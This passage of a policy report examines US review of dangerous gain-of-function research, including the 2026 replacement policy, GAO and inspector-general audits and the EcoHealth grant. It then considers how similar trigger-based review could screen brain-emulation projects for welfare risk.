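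The board has 90 days to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days if the work is urgent because of a declared emergency or national security. NIH then decides. In this respect the board is weaker than the one that two bills in Congress proposed in March 2025. According to GAO, funding would have required that board's approval.

The purpose of the review has also changed. In 2024 the department's reviewers could approve an experiment that would create a dangerous pathogen if they thought the benefits justified the risks and the project met their other criteria. The ITPRB now has to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research at all, and the mitigation plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it that way. A project's benefits may still affect whether the ban covers it, because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing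 a possible contribution to vaccines or drugs against the harm.

Some of the drafting is careless. The U.S. Government permits potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of a mitigation plan says the plan is "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

The funding agencies set up the "independent" board. Its members are officials and specialists in fields that include microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, and they must have no conflicts of interest. The board must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It also writes its own review criteria, whereas the 2024 policy set out seven.

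### Signing for a negative answer

The most useful change adds checks on projects that nobody flags. In 2024 a researcher who decided that a project fell outside both categories did not have to tell anyone. Now every investigator who applies for federal life sciences money has to attest to that judgement in writing. The institution also has to attest that it has evaluated the proposal, and a designated official certifies the application. The funding agency then has to look for risky projects that the investigator and institution missed.

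The ITPRB may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Even a much smaller sample would give some idea of how often researchers wrongly rule their work out, but there is no minimum, so the board could audit none and still comply.

If an experiment may have turned into dangerous gain-of-function research after the grant begins, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. For failing to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind, the researcher or institution can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A deliberately false attestation carries the same penalty, so an honest oversight could in principle be punished just as severely.

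New grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

The policy still doesn't cover most privately funded research. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must look for privately funded projects that meet either definition and report them every year. The government "strongly encouraged" other institutions to adopt similar procedures, as it had in 2024, but this time it added that not doing so might affect their eligibility for federal money later. The government concedes that stopping all such research would take legislation. The order had given OSTP until 1 November 2025 to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding. The new policy came more than eight months after that deadline and assigns the question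 to a working group.

### Computer models

The U.S. Government does not ban purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The administration recognises that the design stage carries risks, and warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). OSTP's response is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor how AI and biology are combining.

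This is a step back in one respect. In 2024 the government encouraged institutions to review dangerous models voluntarily, but the new policy does not.

### Progress by December 2026

The policy set several deadlines, which fall on these dates if the count starts on 20 July:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agencies set up the ITPRB | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance, and officials draw up the list of foreign entities of concern | 17 November 2026 |
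| Institutions set up IREs and name a contact for dangerous gain-of-function research; agencies add the new terms to grants | 16 January 2027 |

The first two dates have passed. By early December, no public notice had come to light that either the board or NIH's guidance existed, though agencies may have made more progress than they have announced. NIH explained in its notice on the new policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension would end only when the guidance and the review mechanisms were in place. Unless that has happened, the paused projects have now been on hold for about a year and a half.

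Institutions need the guidance because the policy contradicts itself about who must do what. One passage requires an IRE only at institutions that propose or support research with the potential to be dangerous gain-of-function research, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. A small college with one federal grant to study pond insects would have to find five qualified committee members under the second rule but none under the first. The policy also gives two deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in the introduction and 120 days later on, and NIH is working to the shorter one.

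NIH is rewriting its general laboratory safety rules at the same time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards and give institutional biosafety committees a stronger role. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### Was the change an improvement?

The government mainly argues that the old rules were muddled. On its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR promises to turn "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". ASPR also expects the new board to restore public trust, and denies that the policy is meant to hold back basic or applied research. Other supporters of stricter rules thought the earlier policies were too weak. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that critics had long complained that those policies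 failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

People who would have had to apply the 2024 policy agreed that it was confusing. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but found it hard to read, short of practical guidance and costly to carry out without extra money. Some feared that institutions would interpret the same rules quite differently. The participants knew the work, but they may not be typical because the organisers invited them through professional networks.

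The new policy has drawn much the same complaint. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear its vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to discourage all infectious disease research.

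The 2025 order had already divided opinion. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, welcomed some of the order's measures but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. COGR, an association of research universities, passed on NIH's warning that laboratories often need a long time to shut down this kind of research safely. The new policy gives institutions more administrative work. *Washington Update*, from FASEB, a federation of scientific societies, lists the committees, contacts and attestations they will have to provide.

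The critics are right that the new policy is less clear. The government kept the vague standard of likelihood but dropped the agent list, the only part of the old test that a researcher could settle by looking something up. The government has a better case on accountability. In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department tell the public more about who reviewed the riskiest projects and how they applied the criteria, and the department had not done so by December 2025. A board that names its members and reports every year would help fix that, if the agencies set it up as described.

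### Copying the older model

Anyone who uses the 2024 policy as a template for another field, such as brain emulation, is copying a design that never properly operated. It left no record of decisions, so evidence about how well it would have worked has to come from the older policies it combined. The 2026 policy has no such record yet either.

The government kept the committee at each institution, the mitigation plan and the escalation to reviewers outside the institution, so the replacement is not evidence against staged review. It also added a signed negative answer with some chance of an audit, which a copy of the older model should include. This takes an honest researcher little effort and lets reviewers estimate how many risky projects they are missing.

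The ban would be much harder to transfer to brain emulation. Researchers need to know before they apply whether the ban covers their work, and American biologists still can't be sure after two decades of argument about which experiments are dangerous. A new field would also need a procedure for changing its rules. NIH dropped the 2024 system more than a year before its successor was ready, and scientists with suspended projects had no way to request an exception.

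## Did the US reviews find the research they were meant to find?

The public evidence doesn't show whether the reviews found the research they were meant to find, because no official audit checked whether reviewers had been right to let projects through. From December 2017 to July 2025, NIH sent four projects to the health department's special review of possible pandemic pathogens. A narrow definition of what qualified probably explains much of that low number. But officials disagreed about how clear the rules were, and the department's reviewers never saw the projects that funding agencies decided not to send.

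### Four referrals in more than seven years

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined how the health department had carried out the 2017 guidance. The auditors compared the department's procedures with five features that GAO looks for wherever accidents are unlikely but could be disastrous, as in nuclear safety. They also interviewed officials and ten outside experts, and read the files of two projects that had gone through the review.

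By September 2022 the department had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. Two of them were already known, because NIH had first funded them in 2013 and the 2014 pause had covered them. In almost five years, the process had identified one project that the pause had not. GAO reported in January 2026 that the total had risen to four.

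| Count | Period | What officials were counting |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Funding pause, from October 2014 | Projects with experiments that the pause covered |
| 3 | December 2017 to September 2022 | Proposals referred to the health department |
| 4 | December 2017 to July 2025 | The same, with one more |
| 200–300 a year | December 2017 to June 2024 | NIH proposals and projects using the 15 agents and toxins on the 2012 list |

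Dividing the four referrals by the hundreds of projects in the last row would not give a detection rate, because no normal experiment could make many of the 15 agents able to start a pandemic. The anthrax bacterium, for example, hardly ever spreads from person to person. Projects also last several years, so the same one can appear in several annual totals. The figure of 21 is a closer comparison, but the pause covered work that might make certain viruses more dangerous in mammals, while the 2017 guidance applied only if the result could cause a human pandemic.

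The reviews that took place had some effect. Researchers changed three of the four projects or dropped parts of them, and the department did not fund the fourth. GAO checked the two older flu projects and found that NIH had written the reviewers' recommended conditions into the grants. The doubts are mainly about how projects reached the reviewers.

### No standard for "reasonably anticipated"

The department's reviewers could review only the proposals that a funding agency sent them. The agency had to refer any proposal that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but no policy explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant until 2024. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain".

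Officials also disagreed about whether the criteria were clear enough. Health department and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) officials accepted that the wording was subjective and said that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance for staff on when to refer a project, which GAO took as a sign that staff needed more help than the official text provided.

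GAO recommended that the department write down a standard. GAO also wanted to judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise, but it couldn't because the department kept their names and qualifications confidential. The department withheld these details because some of its staff had faced threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO replied that officials could describe the group's expertise without naming anyone.

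GAO's 2026 audit found a similar problem with the figures sent to the White House. Twice a year, the health department's agencies report how many projects use a listed agent, how many of those might have a listed effect, and how many are DURC, along with a summary of the risks and safeguards. The public sees none of this, according to GAO, although some officials said they would support releasing general figures. The programme that regulates select agents already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and refuses each year. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more.

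### Research that the rules left out

A system can also miss dangerous research because its rules are too narrow, even if everyone follows them. This was the main concern of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2023). Two of its working groups reviewed the policies after hearing from agencies, researchers, security specialists, publishers and the public. They produced 13 findings, which the full board approved with minor changes on 27 January 2023 (Dev, *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*). The working groups relied on testimony and expert judgement, and did not try to count missed projects.

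NSABB thought the 2017 definition put too much weight on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Officials could overlook a pathogen that was only moderately transmissible and virulent but could still cause a pandemic. The policy also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development, whatever the pathogen. The board wanted to end these blanket exemptions and add a fast review for urgent work.

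The board judged the DURC policies more favorably, because it thought they had achieved their original aim of getting institutions and the government to share the work of review. But the policies covered only a small fraction of life sciences research, and a fixed list of agents is slow to adapt. Some institutions had already chosen to review all their pathogen research, though this meant more work. The board recommended dropping the list and reviewing any pathogen research that might have one of the seven listed effects. It advised against extending review to computer models for now.

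An episode in the select agent programme shows how slowly a list can adapt. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the programme about planned work that could enhance the virus that causes COVID-19. That virus was not on the programme's list. In November the CDC added the type of hybrid virus involved, but the new entry was too specific to cover a different hybrid of the same virus, which researchers at Boston University described in October 2022. GAO reports that the CDC had kept the COVID-19 virus itself off the list because the programme's rules would have slowed testing and drug development.

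### A grant that officials checked but did not refer

The best-documented dispute appears in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal auditor. The report covers three NIH grants, worth about $8 million, to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies emerging diseases. One grant paid for work on bat coronaviruses, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH considered whether each grant needed the department's review and referred none of them.

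In May 2016 NIAID staff read a progress report on the coronavirus grant and told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth answered that the viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and promised to stop and tell NIAID if any of them grew faster than an agreed benchmark. NIAID accepted this and made the promise a condition of the grant. In 2018 it checked the grant again under the new guidance and again decided not to refer it for the department's review, but warned that a result above the benchmark might require one.

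EcoHealth's next progress report was due in September 2019. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021, and received it that August. NIH concluded that one result had passed the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. EcoHealth denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. It said it did not believe the work in either report was connected with the COVID-19 pandemic.

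The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notice. But it found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should give notice. The auditors did not assess the science or decide whether NIH should have referred the grant, so the case does not prove that NIH missed research it should have referred.

The case does show where a system like this can fail even when nobody hides anything. NIAID staff noticed the grant and examined it twice. NIH officials told GAO that staff decided against referring it partly because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, so the viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. After that, the main safeguard was a condition that relied on the grantee to interpret its own results, backed up by a report that NIH failed to chase for almost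 two years.

NIH's records on the other two grants were less detailed. For one, staff noticed a possible reference to enhanced pandemic pathogens, asked EcoHealth for details and settled the matter in a week without consulting NIAID's own review committee. For the other, NIAID said that the application had contained enough information to rule out a referral, but gave the auditors no other documents showing that it had considered one. Under NIAID's procedures, staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion", and the inspector general recommended that NIH check whether they were doing so.

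### Asking people to flag their own work

All of these policies depended on someone involved in a project recognising that it needed review. Under the 2017 guidance, the funding agency did this, relying on what researchers had written. NSABB thought investigators and their institutions should have a larger role, and the 2024 policy made researchers responsible for the first check.

There are good reasons to give researchers and their institutions responsibility for review. Researchers understand their experiments better than anyone else. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biologists, noted that institutions may also work faster than the government, and that giving investigators more responsibility could make them think harder about safety when they design a project.

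Researchers have an incentive not to flag their projects, because they can expect extra paperwork and months of delay if they do, and can otherwise start as soon as the grant arrives. EBRC warned that some institutions might set the threshold for review too high and miss chances to add safeguards, while others might close down whole areas of research because they lacked the staff to review them.

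One commenter in NIH's *Written Public Comments* (2022) wanted to remove officials' discretion over which projects get reviewed. Funding agencies already use checklists for research on people and animals, and a "yes" automatically triggers a review. The commenter proposed the same for enhanced pandemic pathogens, without exceptions. This would stop officials from letting a project skip review when they knew it met the criteria. But while a researcher can see whether an experiment involves a live mouse, someone would still have to predict whether it will make a virus more transmissible before filling in the checklist.

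The October 2024 workshop held by Gillum and colleagues is the best source on how the people responsible for such decisions saw them. The 45 participants discussed the 2024 policy in 16 small-group sessions and two large ones. The organisers recorded more than 200,000 words of discussion, which they sorted by theme.

Participants asked how to define "reasonably" and who would settle disagreements about it. One suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. Participants also did not know what a risk mitigation plan had to contain, who would carry out inspections, or whether existing grants would be covered. Some institutions had stopped preparing until the funding agencies explained their terms. Several participants asked for real cases, with an explanation of why each was worrying. One predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who described their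 work so that it escaped review.

Some of the complaints were mistaken. One participant objected to the word "directly" in the definition of DURC, but the 2024 policy had dropped that word. Another feared having to review routine work on every *E. coli* on campus, although ordinary *E. coli* was not on the agent list. The government's guidance also gave examples of what a mitigation plan could include, contrary to another complaint. These errors support the participants' broader point, because if specialists could misread the policy five months after it came out, a busy virologist filling in a grant application could too.

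The workshop cannot show how often people would have made such mistakes, because the policy had not taken effect and nobody had used it. Gillum and colleagues quote individuals at length but don't report how many people held each view. They tried to include people with different jobs and from institutions of different sizes, but people with strong complaints may have been more willing to accept an invitation. But small colleges with no biosafety specialist were less likely to be invited, and they might have found the policy even harder to apply.

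### Was the research rare, or did reviewers miss it?

There is a good case that few projects qualified. The 2017 test was narrow, as NSABB complained, and also left out natural strains. The CDC told GAO that it had received no requests to fund such research, and the Food and Drug Administration said it had funded none. Every referral came from NIAID, but that is not suspicious, because NIAID is the NIH institute most involved in work on possible pandemic pathogens.

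Some projects may also have changed before they were referred. When NIAID's committee decided that a proposal needed the department's review, the researchers could proceed, remove the risky part or submit a different proposal. Researchers who removed the risky part would not appear among the four referrals, though the system had arguably worked. Others may never have proposed such experiments after seeing colleagues lose their funding in the 2014 pause.

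The evidence that the reviews missed projects is less direct. The referral test had no agreed meaning, and the department could not ask to see what an agency had held back. The inspector general found that staff had settled a doubtful case without consulting their own committee. This evidence shows that officials could have wrongly held back a project without the department finding out, but it doesn't identify one.

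The narrow definition seems to be the larger cause. In the EcoHealth case, the only one with a detailed public record, officials knew about the research and decided that the rules did not cover it. But one case that became famous for other reasons is weak evidence about the thousands of grants that nobody has audited.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The simplest would be counts of the proposals that NIAID's programme officers flagged, that its committee discussed, and that researchers then altered. The low count would be reassuring if staff had flagged hundreds of proposals and recorded good reasons for rejecting nearly all of them, but not if they had flagged only five or six.

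Independent experts could check directly for missed projects by rereading a random sample of the proposals that agencies had not referred. The sample would have to be large because the research is rare. If the experts reread 300 proposals and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, but in a portfolio of 3,000 proposals, agencies could still have missed up to about 30 projects. Rereading every proposal on the viruses most likely to be involved, such as influenza and coronaviruses, would be more efficient.

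Sending the same proposals to several committees would instead test whether they reach the same decisions. If they disagreed, the standard itself would be at fault, and more careful staff would not fix the problem.

The audits did not measure how much relevant research the reviews missed. GAO read the files of two projects that NIH had referred for review and the public documents on a third that NIH had not referred. The inspector general did not assess the scientific judgements. In 2026, GAO described the agencies' procedures but did not test whether staff followed them.

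### What a new system should copy or avoid

A new system that uses a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" should say how likely a result has to be. The health department and its main funding agency disagreed about whether that phrase was clear. A rough probability would help, and so would real cases with the reasoning explained, which the workshop participants asked for. These examples matter more in a new field such as brain emulation, where reviewers have few earlier experiments to compare a proposal with.

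It should also let the reviewers examine projects that nobody has sent them, which the department's group could not do. The signed negative answers and random audits in the 2026 policy are one remedy, if the reviewers actually carry out the audits. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a review board could probably read a summary of every project instead of sampling.

The condition NIAID attached to the EcoHealth grant is worth copying, with corrections. It specified in advance a result that would stop the work, which is sensible when nobody can predict an experiment's outcome. But the funder and grantee need to agree beforehand on how to measure that result, whom to tell and by when, and someone other than the grantee should check the data. The funder also has to notice when a report is late.

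Finally, the system should publish how many projects it considers, refers, changes and refuses. American agencies already collect much of this information and send it to the White House, so publishing it would take little extra work. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a field has little dangerous research or the review is missing it.

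## Could welfare risk be screened with a list of triggers?

A list of triggers could probably pick out the emulation projects that deserve a welfare review, because most of the relevant features are facts about a model that its builders already know. Judging the welfare risk in those projects is much harder, because nobody can yet measure whether an emulation suffered. Virologists may disagree about whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, but they can measure transmission afterwards.

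### Category 1 or Category 2?

Dual-use research of concern is research whose results someone else could later use to do harm. Welfare harm happens while the emulation is running, so a laboratory could cause it even if it kept every result secret.

Category 2 looks like the closer model. It covered the development, use and transfer of a dangerous organism, whether or not anyone meant harm. For an emulation, development would be the first run, use would be each later experiment, and transfer would be sending the file to another laboratory. Two of the old rules also carry over almost unchanged. Reviewers had to ask whether a less risky method could answer the same question, and researchers had to stop if the work became dangerous.

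Welfare risk differs from dual-use risk because containment doesn't reduce it. An enhanced flu virus behind good filters may never harm anyone, so the risk lies mainly in accidents and theft. An emulation on a computer with no network connection could suffer as much as any other, even if the experiment went exactly to plan. Better security also wouldn't resolve reviewers' uncertainty about what kind of thing the emulation is.

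Misuse becomes a concern again once a model can be shared outside the lab. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) calls research on AI consciousness "dual-use" because findings that help careful people avoid creating AI that suffers can also help careless people create it. Anyone with enough computing power could run a published mouse emulation, so most of the suffering might happen outside the lab that built it. The 2024 policy put projects that met both tests under Category 2 review, with a mitigation plan that also covered misuse. The same rule would suit emulations that pose both welfare and misuse risks.

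Animal research is a more obvious precedent, since its committees already judge harm to the subject of an experiment. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) recommends that model for research on lab-grown brain tissue that might be able to feel, with a formal weighing of harms against benefits. But an animal committee already knows that its subject is an animal. With software, somebody first has to decide which programs count as possible subjects, and dual-use review has a procedure for doing this. The best arrangement would probably identify projects with Category 2's method and judge them by the criteria used in animal research.

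### Translating the three-part test

| Part of the test | Category 2 in 2024 | Welfare version |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers work on | A pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that might acquire it | A model of a listed species, with the brain regions linked to feeling, complete enough to work as a whole |
| What the work does | One of four outcomes or actions, such as greater transmissibility | A closed loop of sensing and acting, active pain or reward circuits, learning, or sleep-wake cycles |
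| The judgement | The work might seriously threaten public health | The run might cause serious suffering, given its length and the number of copies |

Birch has already drafted something close to a species list. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The candidates include all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters. Nematode worms, spiders and insect larvae are only "investigation priorities", meaning more research could plausibly make them candidates.

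Birch applies the same categories to software. A complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse would be a candidate if it moved through a real or virtual environment and showed the behavior that made the animal a candidate. A perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would not be, because the worm itself isn't a candidate.

Larval zebrafish are among the next animals neuroscientists aim to emulate, but Birch's rule covers adult vertebrates and leaves larval stages for further study. Whoever wrote the list would have to decide whether to include the larvae, and including them would be safer.

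The choice of brain regions matters more than the number of neurons. Birch (2024), *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, starts from the broad agreement that a brain-dead human is not sentient. Brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, currently lack a working brainstem. Under Birch's rule, an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. This rule would exclude the 52,000-neuron model of mouse visual cortex, which has no brainstem, but might include a smaller model of the brainstem and midbrain.

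Completeness is the hardest feature to define. A trigger set at a minimum percentage of neurons would miss a model like CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulation of an infant, which had only 21 neurons in each region but linked many regions into a simple organism. A better test would be whether the parts form a working path from the senses through the brain to action.

The second part of the test covers how the emulation is run. A closed loop matters because the animal evidence consists largely of behaviour, and a model can't behave without one. Learning matters because a system that learns to avoid something may be avoiding it because it feels bad. The trigger for pain circuits should cover their activation rather than their presence, because any complete emulation would include them as part of the brain map. Applicants should say whether the planned inputs could activate those circuits,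 and whether a badly tuned model could activate them by accident.

Any one of these features should be enough to send a project to the committee. Eon's virtual fly would qualify, because it models the whole brain of an adult insect and runs in a closed loop. The committee could clear it quickly, since trained controllers produce its movements and it learns almost nothing. In such a small field, a few false alarms like this would be a small burden.

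### Counting subjective hours

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. Animal research committees don't have to deal with this. The amount of possible experience in a run is the number of copies multiplied by the hours they run and their speed relative to real time. If 1,000 copies run for 24 hours at ten times normal speed, they live through 1,000 × 24 × 10 = 240,000 subjective hours, or about 27 years.

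A project could reach 1,000 copies unintentionally. A researcher who tests 1,000 settings for a model's unknown values has run 1,000 copies, some of them probably faulty. Slow models, by contrast, simulate little time. Fudan's human-sized model runs 120 times slower than real time, so it would simulate only 12 minutes in a day.

Applicants should report the time that passes inside the model. An experiment that simulates ten days of a mouse's life contains ten days of possible experience, however long the computer takes. Running it slowly only gives the staff longer to notice a problem. The committee should also add up the simulated time over a whole project, or researchers could stay below any limit by splitting one long run into many short ones.

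These totals measure exposure, and an hour of an emulated fly resting is very different from an hour of an emulated mouse in pain. They are more useful for deciding how senior the reviewers should be than for deciding whether to hold a review.

The copies also share a design, so probably either all of them can feel or none can. If reviewers put the chance that they can feel at 1%, the average is 2,400 hours of experience, but this combines a 99% chance of no harm with a 1% chance of 240,000 hours. Category 2 dealt with the same kind of risk, a small chance of very large harm.

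Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one. The question rarely matters in practice, because copies with different settings or inputs soon diverge and a committee can count them separately.

### How cautious should the judgement be?

The simplest rule is to treat an emulated animal the way people would treat a real one. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, proposes this in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) as the "principle of assuming the most". He argues that people should give an emulation the benefit of the doubt because it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching a simulated one involves the same cruel impulse.

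Sandberg's rule needs no theory of consciousness. A committee can look up the animal and apply its protections to the emulation. But laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to fruit flies, so an emulated fly would gain very little. Birch makes this objection to a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider. An emulated rat would also get no protection under the rule where the law doesn't protect laboratory rats. The rule also needs a standard for how accurate a model must be to count as an emulation, and that will be the main question for years.

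Birch's own test requires more evidence, because the emulation has to reproduce the animal's behaviour. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, which an emulation could leave out, but he thinks people should not rely on that possibility.

Under Birch's framework, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could hurt a sentience candidate without considering precautions. Citizens' panels would decide which precautions are proportionate. One of his proposals for them to debate is to require a licence for any company whose work creates "even a small risk" of producing an artificial candidate. Licensed companies would follow a code of practice, which might require them to justify the work to an independent panel, report how many candidates they create, and immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal.

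Birch also wants the rules to stay ahead of the technology, in case a breakthrough comes suddenly. The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, a group in the field, likewise says that people must settle the moral status of emulations before the technology matures.

Butlin and Lappas are stricter about which projects should go ahead. They want organisations that study AI consciousness or build advanced AI to adopt their five principles voluntarily. For now, they think an organisation should try to build a conscious system only if the work would contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. If a team wanted to test antidepressants on a mouse emulation it expected to be conscious, the medical benefit would not be enough by itself to justify building it. Reviewers under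 the 2024 policy could have counted any benefit to society.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and has called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial experience or knowingly risks it. Birch notes that a ban on the clearest routes to artificial sentience would cover neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is a sentience candidate. He thinks the idea deserves debate but leans towards licensing, partly because emulations might replace experiments on living animals. Butlin and Lappas reject a ban because someone could create conscious AI by accident, and research could help people recognise it or avoid creating it.

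Mineault, who dismissed the idea that today's virtual flies are conscious, also points out that their builders must guess many details that a connectome doesn't include, including the delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. The 2024 fly brain model gives every neuron the same settings.

Little of this disagreement affects the models that exist now. Eon's fly fails Birch's test because its emulated neurons don't produce anything like a fly's full behaviour. Butlin and Lappas see little reason to think any existing AI system is conscious. Only Sandberg's rule might cover the fly, and only if Eon's model counts as an emulation. The arguments will start to matter once a fly model behaves like a fly because of its own circuits.

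### Experts who disagree about the evidence

In 2024, reviewers had to consider any result that relevant experts would think had a "non-trivial likelihood" of occurring. Applying this standard to suffering means deciding who the relevant experts are, and that choice could determine whether suffering counts as likely enough to consider.

Butlin and Lappas describe how widely experts disagree about what consciousness requires. Many philosophers accept computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks experience may depend partly on large electrical patterns in the brain, which depend in turn on its chemistry. A committee that agreed with Seth could honestly clear a perfect human emulation on the grounds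 that suffering was at best "technically possible, but highly unlikely", while a committee of functionalists would stop the same project.

The chance of suffering is roughly the product of three probabilities: that software can feel at all, that this model has whatever feeling requires, and that the experiment would make it feel bad. If one reviewer puts these at 50%, 20% and 30%, the result is 3%, which many people would call non-trivial. A second reviewer agrees on the last two figures but puts the first at 2%, and gets 0.12%. Their results differ by a factor of 25 even though they agree about everything in the application.

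Modellers can help work out what the model contains, and animal welfare scientists can help work out what the experiment would do to it. Neither group can settle whether software can feel, and it makes little sense for every university committee to argue about that again for each project. A national body could decide once, in public, how much weight to give the possibility, and revise its decision as evidence came in.

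*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) goes some way towards this. It proposes that we stop asking "Is it sentient?" and ask whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. Reviewers who disagree about consciousness could still agree that a model met the published conditions for a candidate.

People who share Seth's view could object that such a rule builds a theory they reject into the regulations. It does, but at this point the rule only decides which projects get a review. An unnecessary review would waste some months of work, whereas missing a project that needed one could allow hundreds of thousands of hours of suffering. But if emulations could replace some experiments on living mice, each month a committee spends reviewing a virtual mouse also means another month of experiments on animals that almost certainly can suffer.

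Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling than it looks. Birch worries that AI systems trained on human writing can produce convincing signs of feeling because they have learned what people find convincing. He thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations avoid this problem, so people can take their behaviour at face value. But few current projects are pure neuron-by-neuron emulations. Mineault notes that some recent fly projects train a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, or train the connectome itself, which makes the fly's real wiring "beside the point". A committee should ask builders to scramble the wiring, retrain any added parts and run the test again. If the virtual fly still avoids heat or tends a wound, that behaviour is weak evidence about the emulated brain.

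Reviewers of living tissue face the same problem. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, from a November 2025 meeting, notes that organoids can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Participants thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient but had no agreed way to check. They suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities scientists understand better, and defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review mandatory. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* recommends a framework based on Birch's idea of a sentience candidate, which could prompt an extra mandatory review. Possible factors include biological complexity, a connection to an outside environment, and an aim such as reproducing pain responses. These are close to the triggers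 proposed here for emulations. Both groups left the actual thresholds for later work, so emulation researchers can't copy them.

### What the safeguards would cost

Butlin and Lappas recommend running fewer copies for less time, using them in fewer ways and adding capabilities gradually. They also point to the "three Rs" of animal research: replacing animals where possible, reducing their number and refining experiments to hurt them less. They don't estimate how much each measure would hold back research, but the main drawbacks are fairly easy to see.

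| Safeguard | Likely cost to the science |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies and shorter runs | Weaker statistics, and little chance to study learning or sleep |
| A simpler animal, or one brain region | Results may not apply to a whole mammal |
| No body or senses | No behaviour to compare with the real animal |
| Switching off pain circuits | No pain research, and a less complete emulation |
| Simulated painkillers | Changes in other circuits, and extra chemistry to model |
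| Pausing the run at set warning signs | Interrupted experiments, perhaps the most informative ones |
| Restricting access to the model | Fewer outside checks on its accuracy |

The easiest first step is to cut unnecessary copies. A team could test most of its settings on isolated circuits or in runs of a few simulated seconds, and save long runs of the whole brain for the few versions that looked healthy. This would avoid many hours of running faulty models, which are the most likely to be in distress and the least likely to produce a useful result.

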